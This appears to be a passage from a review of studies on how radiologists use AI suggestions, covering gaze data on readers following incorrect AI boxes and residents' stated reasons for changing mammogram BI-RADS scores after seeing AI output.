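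Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only for correct boxes, so their main results do not show how readers follow wrong ones. Their accuracy figures suggest that one radiologist often did follow them. This radiologist's answers matched the boxes in about 95% of cases. Without boxes, the radiologist was right about eight of the 12 lesions that the boxes missed and seven of the 12 normal X-rays that were given a false box. With boxes, the radiologist was right about only two of each. On correctly marked lesions, the same radiologist typically took about five seconds and covered 53% of the lungs, while the other two took 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. However, this radiologist also read quickly without boxes, and three readers are too few to show that a brief search causes people to follow the AI. A larger study could test this by comparing readers' gaze on wrong suggestions they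 followed with their gaze on those they rejected.

### Reasons readers give for changing a score

Researchers can also ask readers why they changed their minds, since clicks and gaze can't show this. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents could see their own earlier scores when they reassessed the mammograms with AI. Whenever they changed a BI-RADS category or their confidence in it, they chose one of three reasons.

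| Reason | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trusted AI over initial judgment | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

These reasons separate two kinds of influence that look identical in a table of switches. A resident who notices an overlooked mass has new evidence from the image, whereas one who switches out of trust in the AI may not have looked again. An analysis of categories alone would miss the confidence changes.

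However, residents may not have meant the reasons literally. Those who changed only their confidence kept their original category, so it is unclear how they could have trusted the AI "over" their initial judgment. Many may have meant that the AI agreed with them and reassured them, which was not a separate option. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in only 57, which fits that interpretation.

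The direction of the changes provides a check on the stated reasons. When the AI found nothing, residents lowered 67 scores and raised 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered 3. So 130 of the 145 changes followed the AI, and 15 went against it. If a second look without AI would have raised and lowered equal numbers of scores, about 30 of the changes had nothing to do with the AI. The true number could be higher, because residents taking a second look might notice the same abnormalities that the AI had found.

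Of the 216 category changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' category and 80 moved further away. Comparing these results across the residents' stated reasons would show whether they improved more when they could see what the AI pointed out than when they trusted it without seeing this themselves.
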